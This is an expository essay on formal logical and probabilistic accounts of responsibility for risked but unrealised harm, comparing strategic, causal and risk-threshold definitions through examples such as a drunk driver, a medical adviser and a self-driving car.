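# Blame for Harm That Was Risked but Did Not Happen: Formal Accounts for Decision-Making Agents

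## The problem and the basic concepts

Formal theories of responsibility use logic, game theory or probability theory to define when an agent counts as responsible for an outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed them for people, organisations and, increasingly, machines that make decisions. Most of these theories start from a harm that has happened and work back to whoever could have prevented it. This method cannot be applied to a near miss, an event in which someone seriously risked a harm that did not occur, because there is no harm to start from.

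*Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a drink-driving case. Alice has to get home from a party. She can leave her car at the bar and take a taxi, with a .01 chance of a crash, or break the law and drive drunk, with a .05 chance. The numbers are arbitrary. Either car may get her home or crash, so there are four possible outcomes.

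Nobody would blame Alice for taking a taxi and getting home safely, and nearly everybody would blame her for driving drunk and crashing. In the other two histories, the result doesn't match the choice, because Alice either prudently takes a taxi that crashes or drives drunk and gets home unharmed. If blame depends on results, there is reason to scrutinize her decision to take the taxi that crashed but not her decision to drive drunk and arrive safely. The reverse is true if blame depends on choices. Gladyshev and colleagues base blame on choices, writing that driving home drunk "can hardly be justified as a correct decision", whether or not there is an accident.

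That verdict makes sense only if the risk remains a fact about the evening after the danger has passed. Their model therefore records both whether Alice crashed and the probability of a crash as facts about the situation she ends up in. After the drunk drive, that probability is .05 whether or not she crashed. They compare this to a coin doctored to land heads with probability .99, which is still a doctored coin when it lands tails.

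### Agents, actions, strategies and groups

The models behind such examples are games in the mathematical sense. An agent is anything that selects among actions, whether a person, a company or a program. Calling a program an agent does not settle whether it can be blamed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), for example, counts AI systems among its "actors" but holds that they cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. In each situation, every agent chooses from a list of available actions. The combination of choices determines the next situation or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next situation. An outcome is a state of affairs that may or may not hold in the resulting situation, such as "Alice has crashed", and a realised outcome is one that does hold.

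A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. Alice makes only one decision, so her strategy is just an action. A group (logicians say "coalition") is any set of agents, including a set of one. A group has a strategy for an outcome when its members can choose actions that guarantee the outcome whatever everybody else does. This notion of ability is demanding because the group cannot rely on the cooperation of outsiders. It is also generous, because the definition of a group does not guarantee that its members could have communicated and formed a joint intention. One influential theory assumes that they could have, as the survey *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) explains.

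Anyone standing before a locked safe can open it in a weak sense, because they can enter the right combination. Someone who does not know the combination cannot make use of this. Many theories therefore count only uniform strategies, in which an agent acts the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart. Under this restriction, the possibility of a lucky guess does not count as an ability to open the safe.

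### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsibility" covers several relations, and in a near miss some can hold without the others. Porter and colleagues, adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, begin with causal responsibility, which an agent has if it was a cause of something, though not necessarily the only or the main one. Blameworthiness requires more, and *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) ties it to acting knowingly. The paper repeats an example from the earlier literature in which a child playing with a pistol kills her father. She caused his death but may not have known what a pistol can do.

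Researchers use the term "accountability" differently. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use it to mean that an agent who was given a task must answer for failing to carry it out, whereas Porter and colleagues use it to mean being open to moral sanction. Legal liability is exposure to legal sanction, typically for breaking a rule such as a speed limit.

Suppose that Alice drives home drunk and arrives safely. She knew what she was doing, so she is arguably blameworthy. She has also broken the law, which in many countries includes endangerment offences, crimes that consist in creating a danger. These judgements seem to conflict with a claim made by Porter and colleagues and by De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, that causal responsibility is a precondition of both moral and legal responsibility. If the thing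 caused has to be a harm, Alice is neither morally nor legally responsible. But the formula that Porter and colleagues analyse is "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and O need not be a crash. Alice did cause a situation in which a crash had a probability of .05. Much of the disagreement over near misses is about whether O can be a risk.

### Before and after, active and passive

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish between attributing responsibility and anticipating it. Attribution is *ex post*, made after everyone has chosen and the result is known. Anticipation is *ex ante* and concerns the responsibility an agent could incur by making a certain choice. Its practical use is in planning. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines it so that an agent can check in advance whether its own actions in a plan may make it responsible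 for a bad outcome.

The time of a judgement is distinct from the information used to make it. A court that tries Alice the following month judges her *ex post*, but it can still assess her choice by the risk she took when she turned the key. Those who defend blame for a near miss likewise judge after the episode is over, but don't let its outcome decide whether the agent is to blame.

The other distinction is between making something happen and letting it happen. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its choice forced that outcome regardless of what others did, and passively responsible if the outcome came about and the agent could have prevented it. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that looks after a plant. The robot does nothing, no rain falls, and the plant dies. Rain would have saved the plant, so the robot did not force its death and is not actively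 responsible. The robot is passively responsible because it could have watered the plant.

Alice never bears active responsibility for a crash, because neither way home makes one certain. She does force the *risk* of a crash up to .05, but that is a different outcome. Passive responsibility is therefore the notion that matters most for risky choices. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) covers only passive responsibility, judged *ex post*.

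### The principle of alternative possibilities

Passive responsibility rests on the old idea that people should not answer for what they could not help. Philosophers now call this the principle of alternative possibilities, after Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. It holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The 2023 paper on Alice credits Frankfurt with proposing the principle, but he named it in order to reject it and wrote that it "is false".

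In Frankfurt's best-known counterexample, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will make him do it, with a threat, a potion or direct interference in Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does not intervene. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did.

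Formal theories mostly concern outcomes and not acts, so this problem affects them less than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out a variant of the principle for consequences, on which a person is responsible for a consequence of an act only if that person could have prevented it. Suppose Jones votes for the Republican candidate, who would have had that extra vote whatever Jones decided. Jones may well be responsible for casting the vote, but it is harder to call Jones responsible for the candidate having it.

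The variant has critics too. The philosopher William Rowe imagines a person who throws a switch and sends a train towards a tethered dog, while someone else stands ready to throw the same switch if she does not. Rowe holds her responsible for the dog's death, though she could not have prevented it. According to the encyclopedia, there is little consensus on these questions. A theory that requires the ability to prevent an outcome therefore relies on a disputed assumption, but this causes no problem in Alice's case, because nobody would make her drive if she chose not to.

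### The three-part template

Dastani and Yazdanpanah trace the usual formal definition to work by Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani in 2013. Its wording varies from paper to paper, but the structure is stable. A group G is responsible for an outcome if and only if:

- **R1:** the outcome occurred;
- **R2:** G had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever agents outside G did;
- **R3:** no smaller group within G had such a strategy.

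R3 is the minimality condition. If a group can prevent an outcome, so can every larger group that contains it, since the extra members need not help. Without R3, the set of all agents would count as responsible whenever any group within it did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes blaming only the minimal group as the standard approach. Several groups can be minimal for the same outcome, and a minimal group can have more than one member.

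A puzzle in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) illustrates R2 and R3. Four community leaders, N, E, W and S, have access to the king's wine. N and E carry 1 and 3 grams of a poison, and W and S carry 3 and 5 grams of its antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either substance left over will kill the king. N and E go first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four add what they carry to the wine. The cup now holds 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, so 4 grams of antidote are left over and the king dies.

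No leader alone had a strategy that guaranteed the king's survival. W and S together did, because if W adds his 3 grams and S holds back his 5, the cup is safe whatever N and E have done. So W and S form a responsible group, and adding N to them would violate R3. There are four such groups: W with S, N with S, E with S, and N with E and W.

The same story shows why the exact wording of "could have prevented" matters. De Giacomo and colleagues define an agent as passively responsible for a result if the agent could have changed it, given what the rest of the world actually did. W meets this definition on his own. The other three dropped their pills, so if he had held his back, there would have been a surplus of 1 gram of antidote and the king would have lived. Under R2, however, W is not responsible alone, because he could not count on S's pill.

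Disputes of this sort over R2 and R3 concern who is responsible once something has gone wrong. R1 determines whether anyone is responsible at all, and accounts of near misses divide over it. Most existing definitions include R1, as Gladyshev and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Under R1, Alice is not responsible on either of the evenings when she gets home safely, however she travelled. Blaming her for the drunk drive takes more than deleting R1, because a crash is possible whether she takes the taxi or her own car, so she has no strategy that satisfies R2 as it stands. R2 must also be restated in terms of keeping the probability of harm down.

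### Two further examples

It can be restated in several ways, but Alice's case is too simple to distinguish them because the option with the lower risk is also the lawful and sensible one. The 2026 paper adds two cases in which no single option has all three properties.

In one example, an agent that advises on health care must prescribe a treatment for a patient who will die with probability .60 if left untreated. Treatment A lowers the probability of death to .55, treatment B to .30 and treatment C to .10. In another, a self-driving car is moving along a highway with a .001 risk of an accident. It can keep its speed, which leaves the risk at .001; speed up, which raises the risk to .005; or stop at a parking lot, which removes the risk.

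| Example | Risk before the choice | Risk under each option |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's way home | not specified | taxi .01; driving drunk .05 |
| Medical treatment | .60 | A .55; B .30; C .10 |
| Self-driving car | .001 | keep speed .001; speed up .005; stop 0 |

The middle column gives the baseline risk, the probability of harm before the agent acted. Every treatment lowers this risk, so even an adviser who prescribes A helps the patient. But A lowers the risk of death by only .05, whereas C would have lowered it by .50, so a patient who survives on A needed luck that C would have made largely unnecessary. For the car, the baseline risk is already low. Keeping its speed doesn't increase that risk, but it means forgoing an option that carries no risk.

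## The view that responsibility requires the harm to have happened

The case for keeping R1 starts from what "responsible for" means. Holding Alice responsible for a crash means treating the crash as her doing, and one event can cause another only if both happened. If she gets home without crashing, her drive caused no crash. It might have caused one, but we don't hold people responsible for everything they might have caused.

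Someone who accepts R1 can still condemn a drunk driver who harms no one. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, take an example from the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a passenger plane that goes into a dive. He broke the rules for pilots but did not cause the dive, which happened because the maintenance staff had not replaced a part when it was due. They suggest that a pilot might lose his licence for breaking the rules, but might go to prison for manslaughter if he caused a fatal crash. A theory based only on the risks that people took could not make this distinction. The pilot and the maintenance staff both risked the passengers' lives, so the theory could not explain why only the staff are responsible for the dive.

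An agent can also be part of the cause of a harm without being at fault. In Datta and colleagues' main example, a user checks a server's cryptographic key with three notaries, services that vouch for keys. All three wrongly confirm an impostor's key, and the user sends the impostor a password. The user followed the prescribed procedure throughout but is still part of the cause of the break-in. So fault and causation can each occur without the other, and someone who keeps R1 can criticise Alice's drive as a fault while denying that she is responsible for any harm.

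This position needs a definition of causation that works when several people have acted. The simplest is the "but-for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails whenever a backup cause would have produced the second event anyway, and fixing this requires a more complex definition.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine their values. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns; each is 0 otherwise. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). As in an assignment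 in a computer program, the right-hand side determines the left, never the reverse.

Factors outside the model determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match. A context is a full setting of these factors. In each context, the equations have exactly one solution, as long as no variable depends on itself in a loop. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had kept the match, one replaces the equation for MD with MD = 0, which is called an intervention, and solves the equations again.

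The equations are deterministic. Because lightning does not always start a fire, Halpern considers writing a probability of .8 into the equation, but this would make the definitions rather complicated. He prefers to include the other factors that make the difference, such as the dryness of the wood or the amount of undergrowth, in the model or its context. In such a model of Alice's evening, the context determines whether her car would crash if she drove it. The figure of .05 then describes what someone who does not know the context should expect, whereas in the model of Gladyshev and colleagues it is a lasting fact about the situation she ends up in.

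Every verdict also depends on the model. If a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer. Halpern considers this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model fits the world better, and that is mostly what people argue about in court.

### The Halpern-Pearl test

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses a test that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In its example, taken from the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. The but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. This is a case of what philosophers call pre-emption, in which one sufficient process produces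 the effect before another can.

The model needs variables for whether Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). The equations are:

- SH = 1 if ST = 1;
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0;
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an event X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** X and the outcome both actually occurred.
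- **AC2:** There is a contingency, a choice of values at which to hold some of the other variables, such that (a) under it, changing X removes the outcome, and (b) under it, leaving X as it was preserves the outcome, even if one resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- **AC3:** X has no superfluous parts. This keeps "Suzy threw and sneezed" from being a cause.

Suzy's throw passes the test. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold BH at 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws, but if she does not, neither rock hits it and it stays whole.

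Billy's throw makes a difference only if Suzy does not throw, so the contingency has to be one in which she does not. Under that contingency, the bottle shatters if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) also requires the bottle to shatter when BH is set back to its actual value of 0. It survives in that case, even though Billy throws, because Suzy has not thrown and Billy's rock does not hit. No other contingency satisfies both parts, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

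If the two rocks had landed at the same instant, the shattering would have been over-determined. The model then needs no variables for hits, because either throw is enough to shatter the bottle. Each throw passes the test under the contingency that the other child does not throw. Halpern later modified the test so that a contingency may hold variables only at their actual values. Neither throw passes this version alone, but the two together do, and Halpern counts each part of such a joint cause as a cause. The modified test keeps AC1, so if both rocks had missed, neither throw would have caused any shattering, however close the rocks came.

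A person can narrowly fail to cause a harm that someone else causes. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers describes two snipers who fire at the same victim. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. Beckers holds that the second sniper, who did not cause the death, is not responsible for it, though his act is "of course still blameworthy".

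### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern therefore set the degree of responsibility of a cause at 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr. B wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had switched to his opponent, Mr. B would have won 6–5, and any one of his remaining supporters could then have changed the result by switching too. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If Mr. B instead wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six people who voted for him has degree 1. The five who voted against him have degree 0, because they did not cause him to win. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter's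 degree is 1/501.

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. If the model does not record whose rock arrived first, her throw is decisive only once Billy's is removed, so her degree is 1/2. In the fuller model it is 1, because holding BH at its actual value requires no change. One might object that in this contingency Billy, who has perfect aim, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If the model rules out such contingencies as unreasonable, her degree is again 1/2.

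These numbers measure how much backup there was, not how dangerous the act was. If Alice takes a taxi and it crashes on a night when her own car would have got her home, her choice of the taxi has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the crash. Driving drunk has the same degree if it ends in a crash that a taxi would have avoided. Chockler and Halpern accept that their definition leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which both seem necessary for moral judgement. They treat the agent's knowledge separately, in a degree of blame.

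Applying the measure to a success can still reveal fragility before anything goes wrong. One use is in checking programs. If a program meets a requirement because of one state alone, that state has degree 1 and there is no backup. If three states would each have been enough, each has degree 1/3, and the program could survive the failure of any two. AC1 is satisfied because the outcome, that the program worked, did happen. The measure can show an engineer that a system came close to failing, but not that anybody was at fault.

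### Power in place of causation

Under the definitions behind R1 to R3, responsibility depends on who could have prevented an outcome, not on what produced it. Besides Bulling and Dastani, Gladyshev and colleagues credit Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao (2020), who call the relation "blameworthiness" and study it in games with incomplete information. Neither sniper alone could guarantee the victim's survival, but together they could have done so by holding their fire. They are therefore responsible as a pair, even if one bullet arrives too late and the sniper who fired it would not be responsible under the Halpern-Pearl test.

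Two definitions by Yazdanpanah and colleagues show the role of R1 clearly. They call a group *forward responsible* for a state of affairs if it is a minimal group with a uniform strategy to preclude it. Once the state of affairs has come about, they call a group *backward responsible* if it had such a strategy at some earlier moment and no smaller group within it did. They prove that the backward responsible groups are exactly those that were forward responsible at some earlier moment.

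In the puzzle about the king's wine, the king dies because all four leaders add what they carry. If S had kept his 5 grams of antidote out of the cup, it would have held 4 grams of poison and 3 of antidote, and the king would have lived. W and S would still have had the same power to save him when they chose, so they would still have been forward responsible. But nobody would have been backward responsible for a death, because no death would have occurred.

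A theory of near misses that drops R1 has to put something else in its place. R2 and R3 are about what a group could have done, not what it did, so in a strategic definition only R1 separates agents who used their power to prevent the harm from agents who did not. The self-driving car that stops at the parking lot has the power to avoid an accident and uses it. Without R1, it would count as responsible for the accident it prevented.

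### Separating cause from power

The causal and strategic definitions can disagree, so it is useful to have both in one model. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) provides such a model, in which all agents move at the same time at each step. In its example, two killers can each add half a lethal dose of poison to a drink. A waiter or either killer can serve the drink, and a guard can intervene. Both killers add their poison in the first step, and the waiter serves the drink in the second. The guard does nothing throughout. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have done so in the third step.

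A group is *causally* responsible if every member made a move that belongs to the same minimal chain of moves sufficient for the outcome. To find these chains, one replaces moves with waiting and checks whether the outcome still follows. Waiting can never be a cause. A group is *passively* responsible, in the strategic sense, if it could have prevented the outcome given everyone else's actual strategies. This is weaker than R2, which requires a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do. *Combined* responsibility requires both kinds.

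| Group | Causal | Strategic (passive) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The waiter's move helped bring about the outcome, but she could not have prevented it, because the second killer was ready to take over. The guard could have prevented it but made no move that contributed to it. Only the killers are responsible in the combined sense, which matches most people's view of the case. The match is partly luck, because Karimian and colleagues do not model what the agents know or intend. The waiter avoids responsibility in this sense only because the second killer had a backup plan, not because she did not know about the poison. Without that plan, she could have prevented the outcome by not serving, and would have been responsible in all three senses.

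Their example also bears on near misses. The killers are responsible for an attempted murder, not a death. The attempt occurs when somebody serves the fully poisoned drink and the guard does not intervene. The model does not include whether the victim drinks it. All three kinds of responsibility in the table require the outcome to have occurred, but because the outcome here is the attempt, the killers are responsible even if the victim leaves the glass untouched.

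Anyone who keeps R1 can use the same device elsewhere. Alice is not responsible for a crash that never happened, but she meets all three conditions for responsibility for driving drunk, because she did drive drunk, could have prevented it by taking the taxi, and is a group of one. The device works well when the danger lies in a recognisable event that people already regard as wrong, but less well for the medical adviser. "The patient received treatment A" is an event, but it does not seem objectionable until one knows that A carries a .55 chance of death and C only .10. Somebody has to decide which events are dangerous enough to count, and R1 to R3 provide no criterion for doing so.

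### Adding knowledge and avoidability

People cause many things that nobody holds them responsible for. Beckers gives the examples of a train that hits a car crossing the tracks illegally and a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. He therefore sets out three conditions that definitions of moral responsibility tend to share: the agent controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that another action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome. For current AI systems, he uses a weak sense of control, in which a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program.

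The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed the most influential formal account of this kind in 2012. Their causal condition, as Beckers restates it, is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. If two snipers hit a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim, both shots are causes. Their knowledge condition requires that the agent could have chosen an action with a lower probability of *causing* the outcome.

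Beckers disagrees with both conditions. The games that Braham and van Hees use go from the players' strategies to the outcome with no steps in between, so they can't represent the fact that one bullet arrived late. Beckers replaces NESS with a stricter relation that follows chains of events and counts an action as a cause only if some alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route.

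Beckers also rejects the Halpern-Pearl test, because of a case in which A loads a gun for B, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Loading the gun did not cause the death. But if C fires only because B does not, A's loading is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl test. Beckers thinks this is wrong, because A's loading did not contribute to the death in either version.

His objection to the condition on knowledge involves a bomb with two switches. An assassin thinks there is a .6 probability that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. The assassin turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain. The colleague leaves the first switch off, and the bomb explodes. The assassin raised the probability of an explosion from .6 to 1 and caused it. But because of the wiring, turning on his switch had a .4 probability of causing the explosion,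 compared with .6 for leaving it off. He minimised the probability of causing the harm, so he would not be responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition.

Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome itself matters first, as in the work of Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner on blameworthiness. But this condition cannot be used alone, because it would sometimes leave nobody responsible. A member of a ten-man firing squad who is sure that the others will shoot does not make the prisoner's death any more likely, and all ten may think the same. Beckers therefore holds an agent responsible for an outcome if the action caused it and another action would either have made the outcome less likely or have left it equally likely while being less likely to cause it. These probabilities are the ones the agent assigned before choosing.

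He adds a degree of responsibility. Let *a* be the action taken and *b* the best alternative, the one that makes the outcome least likely (with ties going to the action least likely to cause it). For an agent who is responsible, the degree is

[Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *b*)] + *w* × [Pr(*a* causes it) − Pr(*b* causes it)],

where *w* is a weight and the second bracket counts as 0 if it is negative. For an agent who is not responsible, the degree is 0.

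Suppose that Alice drives drunk and crashes, on a night when the taxi would have got her home safely. The first term is .05 − .01 = .04. If she instead gets home safely, the probabilities are the same, but her degree of responsibility is 0 because there was no crash. Beckers's definition is a good test of what R1 contributes because it measures the agent's choice entirely by what the agent expected beforehand, but counts that measurement only if the harm happens. Whether luck should affect responsibility this much is the problem philosophers call moral luck.

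### The running examples

The table applies R1 to R3, and then Beckers's definition, to the three examples. The last column assumes that the agents believe the stated probabilities and that any safer option would have averted the harm in question.

| Choice and result | R1 to R3 | Beckers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the taxi and it crashes | not responsible | not responsible |
| Alice drives drunk and crashes | not responsible | responsible |
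| The adviser prescribes A or B and the patient dies | not responsible | responsible |
| The adviser prescribes C and the patient dies | not responsible | not responsible |
| The car keeps its speed and crashes | responsible | responsible |
| The car speeds up and crashes | responsible | responsible |
| Any choice, and no harm results | not responsible | not responsible |

The most surprising entries are for the adviser and for Alice's drunken crash. Under R1 to R3, the adviser is never responsible, even for giving A to a patient who then dies, because R2 requires certainty and no treatment is certain to prevent death. Alice is not responsible for her crash either, since a taxi can crash too. Gladyshev and colleagues use the adviser's case to show that the standard definition is unsuitable where chance is involved. They are right, but the fault lies in R2, so a defender of R1 can agree. Under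 Beckers's definition, which keeps R1, the adviser is responsible whenever a patient dies whom C would have saved. The definition also makes Alice not responsible when her taxi crashes, which removes half of the original puzzle, in which judging by results seemed to blame the prudent choice.

The car that keeps its speed and crashes is responsible under both definitions, because stopping at the parking lot would have ruled out the accident. This seems harsh, since drivers cannot be expected to stop whenever stopping would be safer. Gladyshev and colleagues object to the standard definition because the safest action is not always the best one. A defender can accept the result by distinguishing responsibility from blame. Beckers treats responsibility as the weaker notion and a precondition for blame, and holds that a theory of blame would also have to account for the drawbacks of the alternatives.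 On this reading, the car is responsible for the accident but may still be blameless.

Gladyshev and colleagues object that the standard definition gives opposite verdicts on two cars that speed up, one that has an accident and one that does not, even though the probability of an accident was .005 in both cases. A defender of the definition would reply that the verdicts concern responsibility for an accident, and only one of the cars had an accident. The defender would still criticise the other car for how it drove, perhaps in the same terms as the first, but would not hold it responsible for an accident.

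The reply is consistent but incomplete. Suppose the medical adviser gives treatment A to a hundred patients. About 45 of them will survive, and in those cases the adviser is not responsible under either definition, although it made the same bad choice for all hundred. The defender can call each of these prescriptions a fault, but explaining why requires a standard for judging risky choices that does not depend on how they turn out. Neither the Halpern-Pearl test nor R1 to R3 contains such a standard. Beckers's condition on knowledge comes close, but in his definition it has no effect unless somebody has been harmed.

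## The view that blame begins where an acceptable level of risk is exceeded

The simplest standard for judging risky choices is a limit, set in advance, on how probable a harm may be. An agent that exceeds the limit when it could have stayed within it is responsible for doing so, whether or not the harm occurs. Gladyshev and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition and a logic in their 2023 paper on Alice's way home. They extended the work in *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (2025). In a one-shot game, everybody chooses only once.

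The idea for this view comes from endangerment offences, such as leaving very young children alone at home. The definition replaces the actual harm that R1 requires with an unacceptably high chance of harm, and R2 becomes the ability to keep that chance down. Dastani (2025) notes in *Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* that people who can prevent a risk of harm usually cannot prevent the harm completely.

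### A probability for what could have happened instead

The model is a tree of states. In state s0, Alice chooses between the taxi and her own car, and a second player, the environment, determines whether there is a crash. If she takes the taxi, she ends up in s1 with a crash or s2 without one. If she drives drunk, she ends up in s1′ with a crash or s2′ without one. Every state except an initial one has exactly one predecessor, so any final state can be traced back to the choice that led there.

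Probabilities in this model describe what could have happened instead, whereas in most models of games with chance they belong to actions and describe what will happen next. Each state has a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every set of states. At s2′, where Alice is safely home after driving drunk, the measure assigns .05 to s1′, where she crashes, and .95 to s2′ itself.

The measure must obey the ordinary laws of probability and two further rules. First, the actual state must have a probability above 0, since whatever happened was possible. Second, if a state's measure assigns another state a probability above 0, the two states must have the same measure. At s2′, the crash in s1′ had a probability above 0, so both states have the same measure and the risk of a crash is .05 in both.

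The model prevents luck from affecting judgments of blame by assuming the rule about shared measures. It therefore gives someone who thinks outcomes matter to blame no reason to change their mind. It does show that the opposite view can be held consistently and stated precisely.

### The definition

A group G is responsible for exceeding the acceptable risk level α of some harm if and only if:

- **T1:** the probability of the harm in the current state is greater than α;
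- **T2:** in the previous state, G had a strategy that would have kept this probability at or below α, whatever agents outside G did;
- **T3:** no smaller group within G had such a strategy.

T3 is the minimality condition, as before. If every probability is 0 or 1, a risk above α means that the harm happened, and T1 to T3 give the same results as R1 to R3. The definition therefore extends the standard one to situations involving chance.

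Gladyshev and colleagues set α at .02 for Alice.

| History | State | Risk of a crash | Is Alice responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, crash | s1 | .01 | no |
| Taxi, no crash | s2 | .01 | no |
| Drunk driving, crash | s1′ | .05 | yes |
| Drunk driving, no crash | s2′ | .05 | yes |

T1 fails in both taxi histories, because .01 is within the limit. In both drunk-driving histories the risk is above it. T2 holds there because the taxi would have kept the risk at .01, and T3 holds because Alice is a group of one. (In the text of the 2023 paper, the state in which Alice is responsible without a crash appears as s2, but the paper's own probabilities require s2′.)

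Most people would give the same verdicts on the choices themselves. Under this definition, though, Alice is only ever responsible for the excessive risk, even when she drives drunk and crashes. Anyone who wants to treat the two drunk drives differently needs a separate account of responsibility for the harm, such as Beckers's. A court or an engineer could use both accounts.

### The logic and what it is good for

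Gladyshev and colleagues express the definition in a logic called GRR, short for "group responsibility for taking risk". It adds four main operators to ordinary propositional logic:

- **L(α)φ** means that the probability of φ is at least α;
- **M(α)φ** means that the probability of φ is at most α;
- **[G]φ** means that group G can enforce φ, whatever the other agents do;
- **◇⁻φ** means that there was a previous step and φ was true then.

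With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and H ⊂ G for "H is a smaller group within G", the definition becomes:

Resp(G, φ, α) = ¬M(α)φ ∧ ◇⁻[G]M(α)φ ∧ ◇⁻¬[H]M(α)φ for every H ⊂ G

In words, the probability of φ is greater than α, and at the previous step G could have ensured that it would be at most α, but no smaller group could have. The unusual part is [G]M(α)φ, because in GRR a group has the power to bring about a level of probability. Earlier logics that combined strategies with chance mostly dealt with how likely a strategy was to bring about a result.

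Gladyshev and colleagues prove that GRR is complete, which means that every formula that is true in all the models can be derived from a fixed list of axioms and rules. One axiom is that two groups with no members in common can together enforce whatever each can enforce separately. Because GRR is complete, any general claim about responsibility that cannot be derived is false in some possible situation.

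They also prove that the logic is decidable, so a program can determine whether any given formula is true in some possible situation. An engineer could use this to check whether a set of requirements is consistent before building anything. The requirements might be that one car can always keep the risk of a collision at or below .02 without help from the others, and that it never has to leave its lane. Getting an answer may take a long time, because the number of states to consider grows exponentially.

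Checking a particular case is much faster. Given a finished model, one of its states and a formula, a program can check whether the formula is true there in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. People are most likely to ask after an incident whether a certain group was responsible, and a program can answer that question this way. The formula for a group of ten has a part for each of its 1,023 smaller groups (counting the empty one), but the program only needs to check the ten groups that leave out a single member, because a larger group can enforce whatever a smaller group within it can.

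Someone still has to build the model by listing the states and actions and estimating every risk. If the estimates are wrong, the verdicts will be wrong too.

### A stricter limit can excuse more

Under T1 to T3, an agent acting alone against chance is responsible exactly when it chose a risk greater than α and could have chosen one no greater than α. The table applies this condition to the running examples. The verdicts do not depend on whether anyone comes to harm.

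| Choice | Risk chosen | Smallest risk available | Values of α that make the agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the taxi | .01 | .01 | none |
| Alice drives drunk | .05 | .01 | from .01 to just under .05 |
| The adviser prescribes A | .55 | .10 | from .10 to just under .55 |
| The adviser prescribes B | .30 | .10 | from .10 to just under .30 |
| The adviser prescribes C | .10 | .10 | none |
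| The car keeps its speed | .001 | 0 | from 0 to just under .001 |
| The car speeds up | .005 | 0 | from 0 to just under .005 |
| The car stops | 0 | 0 | none |

An agent who is responsible at one acceptable level of risk, α, need not be responsible at another. If α rises from .02 to .05, the risk of Alice's drunk drive no longer exceeds it, and she is not responsible. It seems natural that a looser standard should permit more, but Gladyshev and colleagues describe this result as surprising, because anyone who can keep a risk down to .02 can also keep it below .05.

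A tighter standard can also permit more, which is much stranger. If α falls from .02 to .005, even the taxi is too dangerous. Alice then has no acceptable way home, so T2 fails and she is not responsible for driving drunk. The same goes for every other drunk driver, even if the limit was tightened to be tough on them.

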